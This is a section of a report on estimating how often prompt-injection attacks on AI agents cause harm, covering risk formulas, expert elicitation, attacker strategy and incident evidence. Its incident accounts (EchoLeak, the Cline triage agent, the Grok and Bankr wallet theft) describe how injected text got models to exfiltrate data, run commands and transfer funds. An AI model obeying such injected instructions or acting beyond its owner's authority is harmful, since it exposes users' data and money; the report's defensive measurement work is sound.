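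Attack graphs can represent some of these connections. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes a list of facts about a system with several agents, including which agents share a memory that persists between runs, and works out the routes an attacker could follow. In tests on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, the program found attacks that passed through several agents. To estimate an attack rate, the analyst still needs a probability for each step.

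Some attacks skip stages that the tree treats as required. A hidden instruction that only distorts a summary needs no permission, so the analyst should set p to 1 for that attack or draw a separate tree for it. Harm can also occur without an attacker. Van hamme and colleagues describe an agent that makes a mistake in a routine database command and corrupts customers' bookings. A tree that starts with the launch of an attack omits such harm, although the company's losses would include it.

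Every tree also leaves out the attacks that nobody thought of. Schneier advises having someone else add to a finished tree, and repeating this over several months if necessary, but accepts that an analyst may still forget an attack. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current risk models may in effect give only a lower limit on the total risk. In the data-theft tree, for example, an unlisted fourth surface would raise the 4.9%. The figure for a single listed path can still be too high if its compliance rate is pessimistic.

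## Putting numbers on stages nobody has tested

Case A in the last section gave an estimate of 18 harms a year per million agents. Two of its inputs, the filtering rate and the harm rate, were guesses of 50%, because nobody had measured them. An analyst can replace a guess like this by assuming that every attack passes the stage, borrowing a rate from a similar system, running a small test, or asking experts. The choice of method determines what the analyst can claim about the result.

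### What each method supports

If case A's filters stopped nothing and every completed action did harm, the estimate would rise from 18 harms a year to 72. If the other inputs are right, 72 is an upper bound for this path, even if the filters and the model tend to fail on the same attacks. It does not cover harm from other paths, or from attackers more skilled than those in the tests.

Most benchmarks already make this assumption about delivery and filtering, so their scores are upper bounds on the end-to-end rate for the attacks they contain. A low bound can be enough for a decision; for example, an operator who could tolerate 72 harms doesn't need to measure the filter. A high bound is much less useful because the true rate may be far lower, and comparing the bounds of two systems doesn't show which is safer.

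A rate borrowed from another study supports only a conditional claim, such as "if our staff behave like Anthropic's testers, they will approve 86% of harmful requests". One way to judge whether the condition is reasonable is to compare rates from several systems. In the approval studies described in the section on permissions, rates ranged from 24% to 86%, depending on the prompt and the people. For an untested office, that range better reflects the uncertainty than the statistical error of any one study.

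A small test measures the operator's own system, and it works best for stages that attacks often pass. If 30 of 40 employees approve a fake permission prompt, the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 87%, much narrower than the range of 24% to 100% used in the last section. Small tests are much less useful for rare events. A model that obeys none of 100 test injections might still have a true rate of 3%, and at that rate 10,000 exposures would lead to 300 obeyed instructions.

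Experts can help estimate quantities that nobody can test in time, such as how many people will attack next year, but their answers are evidence only of what informed people believe. Experts on ordinary hacking can draw on decades of incident records, whereas experts on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have not occurred, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out. Experts on attacks against AI agents are probably somewhere in between, since they have many laboratory results but few records of real attacks.

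### A method built for cyber misuse

Two papers from the research organisation SaferAI show how to collect expert judgements systematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states.

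Both papers are about how much AI helps human attackers break into ordinary computer systems. The AI is the attacker's tool and not the target, so none of their results is a rate for prompt injection. The structure is still useful for agents:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The product of the first two terms is N in this report's formula. Murray and colleagues separate them because AI could attract new attackers or let existing ones attack more often. They divide the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 goals, such as gaining access or stealing data. Each scenario includes only the steps whose failure would stop the attack, and the estimate for each step assumes that the previous one succeeded.

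In some scenarios they set reconnaissance to 100%. This does not inflate the estimates, because a group that fails at reconnaissance never launches its attack, so the failure already appears as fewer attempts. They also leave out any factor for AI developers' safeguards, reasoning that determined attackers can currently get around them. This omission is an upper-bound assumption, which makes the estimates too high to the extent that safeguards stop people.

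No data link benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so the experts estimate the relationship. Each expert looks at a benchmark task, supposes that it is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, and estimates how often attackers with that AI would complete a given step. Answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty give a rough curve from benchmark score to step probability. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

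An analyst could ask similar questions about agents, such as "If a model obeys 5% of the attacks in this benchmark, how many of 100 hostile emails from real strangers would it obey?" Repeating the question for benchmark scores of 0.1%, 1%, 20% and 50% would give a curve for *c*, the compliance rate.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert had 50 questions to answer, covering ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them. This is a form of the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core features as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and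 controlled interaction. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and that estimate is probably the better guide to today's models. With the late 2025 AI, estimated damage increased the most for amateur phishing. None of the four terms in the formula was the main cause of the increase across all scenarios.

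On the ransomware scenario, Claude's estimated probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimated quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times Claude's. The humans also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities, which Murray and colleagues suggest may be because a probability cannot exceed 100%. For an agent, a panel's estimate of N should therefore have a much wider range than its estimate of *c*.

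Agreement doesn't show that the experts are right, and some answers looked careless. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. In a separate check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more useful for setting priorities.

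### Carrying the uncertainty through

An analyst who multiplies only an expert's best guesses wastes the expert's lowest and highest values. In an invented example, suppose every attack reaches the agent's filter, every completed action does harm, and the analyst is unsure about the three stages in between.

| Stage | Low value (25% chance) | Best guess (50% chance) | High value (25% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
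| Attack passes the filter | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Model complies | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Action goes through | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Multiplying the best guesses gives an end-to-end rate of 0.25%, or 2.5 harms per 1,000 attacks. To see the spread, the analyst can run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one value for each stage according to its chances, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. Here there are only 27 combinations, so it is possible to work out the exact result:

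| Result | End-to-end rate | Harms per 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Product of best guesses | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| Median | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| Mean | 0.81% | 8.1 |
| 90% range | 0.016% to 2.5% | 0.16 to 25 |

The mean is more than three times the product of the best guesses because the high values are much further from the best guesses than the low values are. There is only a one in 16 chance that the filter and the model are both at their high values, but that case accounts for nearly half of the expected harms. An operator who budgets for 2.5 harms would have too little money on average.

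The calculation also assumes that the three errors are unrelated. If the analyst took all three rates from tests with weak attackers, all three are probably too low. In the extreme case, the rates are all low, all at the best guess or all high. The mean then rises to 2.6%, and there is a 25% chance that the true rate is 10%. Murray and colleagues allow for shared errors by taking every value in a simulation run from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together.

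Real simulations use smooth distributions instead of three values. Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution for probabilities, because it stays between 0 and 1, and the PERT distribution for quantities. The mean of a PERT distribution is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the most likely number of attempts is 10 and the lowest and highest values are 5 and 105, the mean is 25. Experts tend to report the most likely value, so an analyst who treats it as the mean will underestimate quantities with a long upper tail.

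The human experts' estimates for ransomware were so skewed that the mean increase in risk was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values. AI seemed to reduce the risk in two scenarios, partly because Claude's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which pulled the mean down.

A simulation like this accounts for uncertainty about the rate, but not for chance variation in how many attacks cause harm. Even if the rate were exactly 0.25%, there would be an 8% chance that none of 1,000 independent attacks did any harm. The simulation may also miss rare disasters, because the experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

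### The multiple-stage objection

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of passing each one and put his overall chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, used the forecast as an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many stages, multiplies their probabilities and gets an answer that is far too low.

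Yudkowsky blames three habits for estimates that come out too low. People estimate the later stages without really imagining that the earlier ones have succeeded. They leave out other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the end-to-end estimate. For example, an attack that passes each of six stages 90% of the time succeeds end to end 53% of the time, but a cautious analyst who estimates 70% for each stage will get 12%.

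Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that the probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages and that no other route seemed nearly as likely. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used it all the time. Neither side offered a systematic comparison, so the exchange doesn't show how often the method fails.

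Failing to condition on earlier stages can make the estimated success rate of an attack on an agent too high or too low. An email that gets past a good filter may come from a skilled attacker, which is a reason to raise the estimate of compliance. But in the LLMail-Inject contest, the emails that got past the filters were the weaker ones, so multiplying the separate rates gave an estimate about four times too high.

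Using fewer stages also helps. Murray and colleagues avoid adding a stage whose failures are already counted elsewhere. They also leave a stage whole when experts know how often it succeeds but not how it succeeds. For instance, if a company knows how often phishing leads to a break-in, dividing the break-in into smaller stages would replace a known rate with several guesses.

To allow for missing routes, an analyst can add a "leak" term, the chance that an attack succeeds by a route outside the model. If the listed routes have a 5% chance of causing a loss and the leak is 2%, the total is 6.9%, assuming independence. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, so their totals leave out such routes. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which adding routes makes the total too high. Ten independent routes at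 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one works, but if the true figure for each is 1%, that chance is under 10%.

As a last check, the analyst asks someone who hasn't seen the chain to estimate directly how many of 1,000 hostile emails would end in a theft. If the chain gives 0.25% and the direct estimate is 3%, at least one of them is badly wrong. The analyst can then look for a stage or a missing route that could explain the twelvefold difference. The direct estimate could be the wrong one, since the person giving it may have forgotten the filter.

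### An attacker who chooses

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even well-conditioned probabilities can mislead when the attacker is intelligent. They criticise a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it does. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist who learns of a risk assessment may respond by avoiding the attacks it ranks as most likely, which would make the assessment wrong.

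Attackers can do their own research, so keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one or moderately against both. A standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so a defender who follows it spends the whole budget on protecting against B.

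If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they can use B when it will (a 60% chance) and switch to A when it won't. This raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), and dividing the budget becomes the better choice, saving 576,000 lives on average instead of 540,000. People who attack agents can test their attacks in advance by practising on a private copy.

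Past data can mislead for the same reason. Brown and Cox invented these results for two groups of attackers:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups do about twice as well with B, so defences that push them from A to B would roughly double their success rate. A defender who saw only the totals would still strengthen the defences against A. An agent's operator could make the same mistake if skilled attackers had mostly used shared documents and amateurs had mostly used email, because email would look safe in the logs.

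Other risk analysts accept much of this criticism and respond by modelling the attacker's decision. Gregory Parnell, quoted in Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, argues that treating an adversary's decisions as random hazards can change how risks rank and may underestimate them. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compares event trees, decision trees, game theory and other methods on the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material.

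An invented example shows how the answers differ. Injections succeed 3% of the time by email and 1% through shared documents, so attackers use email. The operator then installs a filter that cuts the email success rate to 0.5%.

- **Fixed choice:** an event tree that assumes attackers will keep using email predicts 0.5%.
- **Game theory:** each side picks its best option given what the other does. Attackers who know about the filter switch to documents, and the rate is 1%.
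- **Adversarial risk analysis:** the defender models the attacker's decision but puts probabilities on what the attacker knows and wants. If there is a 70% chance that attackers learn about the filter, the estimate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 0.5%, or 0.85%.
- **Robust planning:** the defender prepares for the worst of the plausible choices, which is again 1%.

Brown and Cox recommend robust planning because the defender may have no good way to estimate what the attacker knows. Adversarial risk analysis needs such estimates, but it doesn't require the attacker and defender to have the same information. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) gives the example of a shipowner deciding how to protect a vessel from pirates. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) acknowledges that the method takes more work. Red teaming, in which people play the attackers, is an alternative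 that takes less work. The US National Academies considered it a robust technique for finding weaknesses, but said it doesn't directly show how to divide a budget between defences.

Brown and Cox's criticism applies mainly to how often attackers try, which surface they use and how good their text is, all of which they control. An analyst can still use a compliance rate measured on a fixed set of attacks, because a model's response to a particular text doesn't depend on anyone's strategy. But the analyst should calculate separate totals for different kinds of attacker and assume that each uses the surface that works best for it.

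### FRIESA-K and the precise score

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a formula for agents and robots called FRIESA-K:

risk = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K

F is the frequency of the threat, Rᵢ is how easily it can reach the system, and E is how easily an attacker can exploit it. S is the severity of the final outcome, and A is how far the damage spreads. K, which measures the defences, is the chance of a catastrophe without them divided by the chance with them. Karim and colleagues calculate a score of 2,563,283 for a warehouse robot and 966,412 for an agent that processes loan documents.

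These scores have no unit. They come from default inputs that are "not calibrated to monetary or physical loss units", according to Karim and colleagues, who ask readers to use the scores only for comparison.

The comparison also depends on the defaults. The robot's score is 2.65 times the loan agent's. Its default severity is 1.8 million, compared with 0.9 million for the loan agent, and its default value for A is 1.65, compared with 1.25. Those two inputs alone produce a ratio of 2.64, and the other inputs almost cancel out. The robot therefore scores as riskier almost entirely because the defaults assume its failures are worse.

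Karim and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations with uncertain inputs. The robot's mean score was 2,553,038, and 5% of the runs scored above 6,766,279. More runs would make the mean more stable but not correct a wrong default. The formula also treats the five terms in its numerator as independent, which Karim and colleagues list as a problem for future work. Jackson and colleagues find the same weakness in some models based on FAIR, an established method for estimating financial losses from cyberattacks.

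FRIESA-K is more useful for comparing two defences on the same robot, because severity and spread then cancel out. In the robot example, the defences reduce the chance of a catastrophe from about 77% to 51%. That result still depends on default rates for how quickly the robot moves between states such as "compromised" and "contained", but an operator could measure those rates in tests.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, rather than exact values when data are scarce. The scores for the robot and the loan agent differ by less than one such band.

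## Checking estimates against incidents

Case A, the estimate for agents that read ordinary web pages, came to 18 harms a year per million agents. If a developer watched a million agents for a year and found 500 harms, or none, the estimate would clearly be wrong. Public evidence is much thinner, consisting mostly of scattered reports, many of which don't involve a victim.

### What each kind of report proves

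| Report | What it proves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's demonstration | The attack can work in a set-up that the researcher built | Morris II, the worm tested on email assistants |
| Flaw in a live product | The attack could have worked on customers until the developer fixed the flaw | EchoLeak |
| Attempt in the wild | Someone wants to do this and has tried | The fake software documentation that Zscaler found |
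| Confirmed attack with victims | An attack has passed every stage at least once | The two 2026 cases below |

Published lists of incidents often mix different kinds of entries, so the number of entries is not the number of real-world attacks. For example, the survey by Brodt and colleagues includes laboratory studies, a data leak through Slack's AI assistant and the transfer of funds from a cryptocurrency agent called Freysa.

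News coverage has the same problem, because it shows how hard researchers are looking for flaws but not how often criminals use them. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in about ten days. One of them, Manifold Security, found that any other browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail.

An attempt in the wild is better evidence of motive, but it does not show whether the later stages of the attack succeeded. In Zscaler's case, the only payments Infosecurity Magazine described came from the company's own test agent.

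### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw mentioned in the first section, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The attacker only had to send one email, but the attack depended on an employee asking Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the safeguards failed in turn:

1. **Filtering:** Microsoft's injection classifier did not flag the email.
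2. **Model compliance:** Copilot read the outsider's text alongside internal files and followed it.
3. **Permission:** the filter that removes outside links from Copilot's replies let one through.
4. **Permission:** the browser rule that limits which sites a reply can contact did not stop the data from leaving.

The data left as soon as the reply appeared on the screen, so the employee never had a chance to refuse.

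Suppose an analyst in early 2025 had given the classifier, the link filter and the browser rule a 10% chance each of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would have been 0.1%. But researchers had designed one email to get past all three, so the chance for that email was probably far higher before Microsoft fixed the flaw and about zero afterward. An average failure rate would have been a poor estimate both before and after the fix.

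The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and both companies published details in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so "real-world" in the full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper means only that the flaw was in a real product.

Severity scores can't replace missing data on attack rates, because they describe how serious a flaw is, not the probability that someone will use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the severity of EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

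### Two confirmed attacks in 2026

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of the command-line tool made by Cline, which develops a coding agent. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the altered version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent, on users' computers without their consent. The attacker stole no user data.

The incident began with a different agent, which Cline set up in December to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report for it to read, so delivery was easy. The main failure was in permissions, because the agent could run shell commands and its workspace shared storage with the process that published new releases. A security researcher reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then tried to cancel the stolen credential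 but deleted the wrong one, so the attacker was still able to complete the attack eight days later.

The evidence for the compliance stage is weaker. Cline's report explains what an attacker "could" have made the agent do, but doesn't show that it happened. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found the researcher's test code before he had announced the injection flaw, and then used the flaw.

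The other case is a theft of cryptocurrency in May. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on the social network X. Bankr, an agent that moves cryptocurrency on instructions posted there, had automatically created a wallet for that account. An attacker got Grok to post a transfer instruction, and Bankr carried it out. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. The entry's text is AI-generated, so the best evidence is Bankr's own statement confirming that a prompt injection caused the transfer, quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

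Grok failed at the compliance stage, and Bankr failed at the permission stage by treating Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner. The attacker had already widened the wallet's permissions by giving it a membership token that unlocked large transfers. At the last stage, the attacker only partly succeeded. According to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* (2026), 80% of the funds came back after people identified and contacted the attacker, which would reduce the loss from $175,000 to $35,000.

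Both cases left public evidence, a software release in one and cryptocurrency transactions in the other. An attacker who quietly copied a company's documents would leave much less. The confirmed cases may therefore be typical only of publicly visible attacks.

### The missing denominator

Turning a count of attacks into a rate requires knowing the number of agents, tasks or exposures. Ten confirmed attacks in a year would be a rate of 10 per million agents if a million agents were in use, and 0.1 per million if 100 million were.

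Counts of security advisories, which are public notices of flaws, are also hard to compare without knowing how many people use each product. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) gives figures from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The workflow tool n8n had 57 advisories, and the coding agents Claude Code and Roo-Code had 22 and 11. If Claude Code had 100 times as many users as Roo-Code, it would have one-fiftieth as many advisories per user. Popular projects also attract more researchers, and careful projects publish more of the flaws those researchers find.

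Some developers publish usage figures for their agents. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), notes on a talk by two members of Salesforce's security team, reports about 1.8 million prompts a day on the company's Agentforce platform, from 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 active agents. The team's monitoring produces fewer than 30 alerts a day that need investigation, or about one per 60,000 prompts. Sobti's *How Agentforce Runs Secure AI Agents at 11 Million Calls Per Day* measures the same platform's usage in agent calls, which would make the alert rate about one per 370,000 calls.

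The alert and prompt counts don't give an attack rate. The alerts mark unusual behaviour, such as an agent reading far more records than it normally does, and many may have innocent causes. An attack that looked like normal work would raise no alert. Most of the prompts presumably involve no hostile text, so they can't all be counted as exposures. Salesforce cannot check how many do because the prompts are its customers' private data.

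In *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), OpenAI reported, without giving counts, that it had not yet seen "significant adoption of this technique by attackers". OpenAI is well placed to know, but an analyst can't turn the statement into a number without knowing how much activity the company examined and how much adoption it would call significant.

### No incidents in *n* exposures

A record with no incidents still puts an upper limit on the rate, provided the denominator is known. If each exposure has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n independent exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

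(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of n exposures causes harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 10,000 exposures, the limit is 0.03%. It rises to about 4.7/n if one exposure causes harm and 6.3/n if two do.

Willison (2026) discussed a test in which about 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 0.05% per attempt. An attacker succeeding at that rate would have a 39% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Willison still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

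The 0.05% limit may be too low, because the attempts were probably not independent. If the 6,000 messages were variations on 300 ideas, and all the variations on an idea tended to fail together, the limit would be closer to 3/300, or 1%. Either limit applies only to attackers like the people who took part.

The number of exposures, n, is easy to confuse with the number of pages read. At the crawl rate of one affected page in 124,000, an agent would have to read about 1.2 billion pages to have 10,000 exposures. Dividing by pages read gives a valid rate per page, but the limit from 10,000 pages is far too loose to test case A, which predicts 18 harms in 10 billion pages.

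To test case A's estimate with a clean record, a company would have to observe its agents for long enough to expect three harms. That would take two months for a vendor with a million agents and 167 years for a company with 1,000. For most companies, then, a clean record is almost no evidence about an estimate as low as case A's. It is better evidence about a high estimate. If a company expected six harms a year from its assistant, it would have only a 0.25% chance of a clean year.

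The rule of three can also test a claim that detectors miss very little. Zhang and colleagues read 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both of their detectors had passed as clean, found no hidden text, and concluded that misses were rare. But finding none in 100 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%, or about 1,800 résumés, compared with about 720 real cases that the detectors had found in the same set. They do treat their overall figure of 1% as a lower limit.

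### Updating an earlier estimate

The rule of three ignores everything the analyst knew beforehand. A gamma-Poisson update combines the earlier estimate with the new record. The Poisson part assumes that harms occur independently at a steady rate. The gamma distribution describes the analyst's uncertainty about that rate using two numbers, a and b, which act like a previous record of a harms in b years of observation. Its mean is a/b. After x harms in a further T years of observation, the mean is:

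new estimate = (a + x) / (b + T)

In case A, one unit of observation is a million agents for one year. Setting a to 0.5 and b to 0.0114 gives a 90% range of about 0.2 to 170 harms, which matches the range in the earlier section. The median is 20, close to the estimate of 18, and the mean is 44 because the distribution has a long upper tail. Since b is only 0.0114 of a unit, the original estimate carries as much weight as observing 11,400 agents for a year.

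Suppose a vendor then monitors 100,000 agents for a year, so T is 0.1. If it finds no harm, the new mean is 0.5 / 0.1114, or about 4.5. The table also covers the case where the vendor detects only one harm in ten, which reduces the effective T to 0.01.

| Harms found | Estimate if all harms come to light (90% range) | Estimate if 10% come to light (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data | 44 (0.2–170) | 44 (0.2–170) |
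| 0 | 4.5 (0.02–17) | 23 (0.1–90) |
| 1 | 13 (1.6–35) | 70 (8–180) |
| 5 | 49 (21–88) | 260 (110–460) |

All estimates are in harms per year per million agents. If every harm is detected, finding only one lowers the estimate, because the original mean implied about four. If only 10% of harms are detected, finding one raises the estimate, because several others probably went undetected.

These ranges are too narrow if harms come in bursts, as they probably would in case A, because a quiet year is weak evidence about the next burst. An analyst can reduce the problem by counting attack campaigns instead of individual harms and estimating the size of a campaign separately.

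### Attacks that nobody notices or reports

If r is the share of harms that are discovered and n is the number of exposures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/(r × n) on the rate of harm. With r at 10%, no known harm in 10,000 exposures gives a limit of 0.3%, compared with 0.03% if every harm were discovered.

A harm comes to light only if someone notices it and discloses it. If 20% of victims notice and half of those tell anyone, then r, the share of harms that come to light, is 10%. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, between 8.6% and 25% of people noticed anything unusual, depending on the warnings they saw, so 20% is not especially pessimistic.

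Some attacks are invisible to the victim's own security tools. ShadowLeak, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, could have sent data from a user's Gmail to an attacker through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the stolen data might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or employer, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out.

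General-purpose detectors can miss most of what they are meant to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard caught five and PromptArmor caught seven. PromptArmor flagged 12 résumés in total, so an employer relying on it might have estimated the problem at about a tenth of its true size. DataSentinel caught 87, but only by flagging nearly every résumé. The detectors would probably do better on injections that contain explicit instructions, which few of these résumés contained.

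Disclosure rules may lead firms to report more of the attacks they notice. Help Net Security lists deadlines ranging from four hours for major incidents under the European Union's DORA rules for finance to 15 days under California's SB 53. But the rules don't help with attacks that go unnoticed, and reports to regulators don't necessarily become public.

An operator can measure its detection rate by staging harmless attacks on its own agents without warning the people who monitor them. If they notice 6 out of 20 attacks, the detection rate is about 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 52%. Salesforce planned a related exercise, in which a red team attacks its agents so that the security team can tune the monitoring. The detection rate should be measured on new attacks, because a monitor will do better on attacks that were used to tune it.

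### Near misses

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later a similar sequence at Three Mile Island melted about half the reactor core. Anyone counting only accidents would have recorded the Davis-Besse event as a success.

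Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied such events. For each one, its analysts take the failures that happened as given and use the plant's event tree to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the core. If that chance is at least one in a million, the event counts as an accident sequence precursor. Nuclear accidents are too rare for analysts to measure their rate directly, but precursors happen often enough to show whether the risk is changing.

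The same method works for agents. The table applies the success rates from the email example in the first section to a firm that receives 100 hostile emails a year.

| Event | Expected number | Chance of seeing none all year | Chance that the event leads to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile email reaches the model | 15 | Almost 0% | 4% |
| Model obeys | 3 | 5% | 20% |
| Action goes through | 1.2 | 30% | 50% |
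| Harm | 0.6 | 55% | 100% |

A firm that counts only harms has a 55% chance of recording none in a year and learning nothing else. If it counts every time the model obeys an attacker's instruction, it will almost certainly have something to count. If the model obeys three such instructions in a year, and each has a 20% chance of leading to harm, the firm can estimate 0.6 harms a year even if none occurred.

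The analyst should pick one row and multiply. Weighting every event by how far it got and adding the weights counts some of the risk more than once. In the original example with 1,000 emails, that method gives 17.4 expected harms instead of six.

The method needs the chances in the last column, which have to come from tests. If the approval step is weaker than it appeared in the tests, the estimate will be too low. The analyst can detect this from the log, which will contain more completed actions than expected.

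For each near miss, a useful log would record:

- the hostile text, the channel it came through and the time it entered the model's context
- the filters' scores, including for text that they let through
- the model version, the user and the agent involved
- every tool call with its arguments, and whether a rule or a person stopped it
- what happened afterwards, and how anyone found out

It would also record how many items the agent read in total, to supply the denominator.

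Existing logs often fall short of this. Salesforce's early logs recorded what had happened but not which agent had done it, so the security team could not tell a busy user from a compromised agent. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes another case, in which a user of GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research summaries, reported a wrong answer. The log let an analyst rule out a model error and a manipulated web page, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the user's own collection. But the log did not show which part of the program had loaded the document, so the analyst still had 1,518 places in the code to consider. Checking them by hand would have taken hours.

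Cai and colleagues built a tool that found the entry point in all eight incidents they studied, but it covers only applications that follow a fixed workflow. Agents that choose their own next step, such as OpenClaw, are harder to trace and probably need better logs from the start.

Full logs also store private emails and documents, which creates a new target for thieves. An operator could keep the full text only for items that a filter or rule has flagged and for a small random sample of the rest. Without the sample, the log would miss every attack that no safeguard noticed.

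Developers rarely publish this kind of record. The closest may be Anthropic's May 2026 account of security incidents that led it to change its defences. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* (2026) summarises the account, whose incidents include prompt injections and data that left through approved websites. Such an account shows which stages fail, but an analyst would also need to know how often each one held.

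### Why attacks may be rare when models often obey

In the first section's example, deployment C had a compliance rate of 20% but an expected rate of only one harm in twenty years. A low field rate is therefore compatible with a high benchmark score and has at least four possible explanations.

There may be few capable attackers. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* quotes Google's explanation that the injections in its web scan were crude because attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale". If this is the main reason, a near-miss log would contain few exposures.

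Attacking agents may earn little money. If the agents visiting the fake documentation site were spread evenly across the 26 models Zscaler tested, the attacker would need about 6,500 visits to make $3,000 from $3 licence keys. Ordinary phishing may pay better. The Grok theft was worth far more, but cryptocurrency transfers are public, and the attacker returned most of what was stolen.

Defenses at the later stages may be strong, so that models obey the attacker's instructions but the surrounding software stops the action. A log would then contain many obeyed instructions but few completed ones. This would be the most reassuring finding, because the protection would remain if the number of attackers grew.

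An almost empty incident log may mean that there are few attackers, or that attacks are common but nobody sees them. Running test attacks can help distinguish the two. If the monitoring catches most of the test attacks, an empty log is good evidence that few people are trying.

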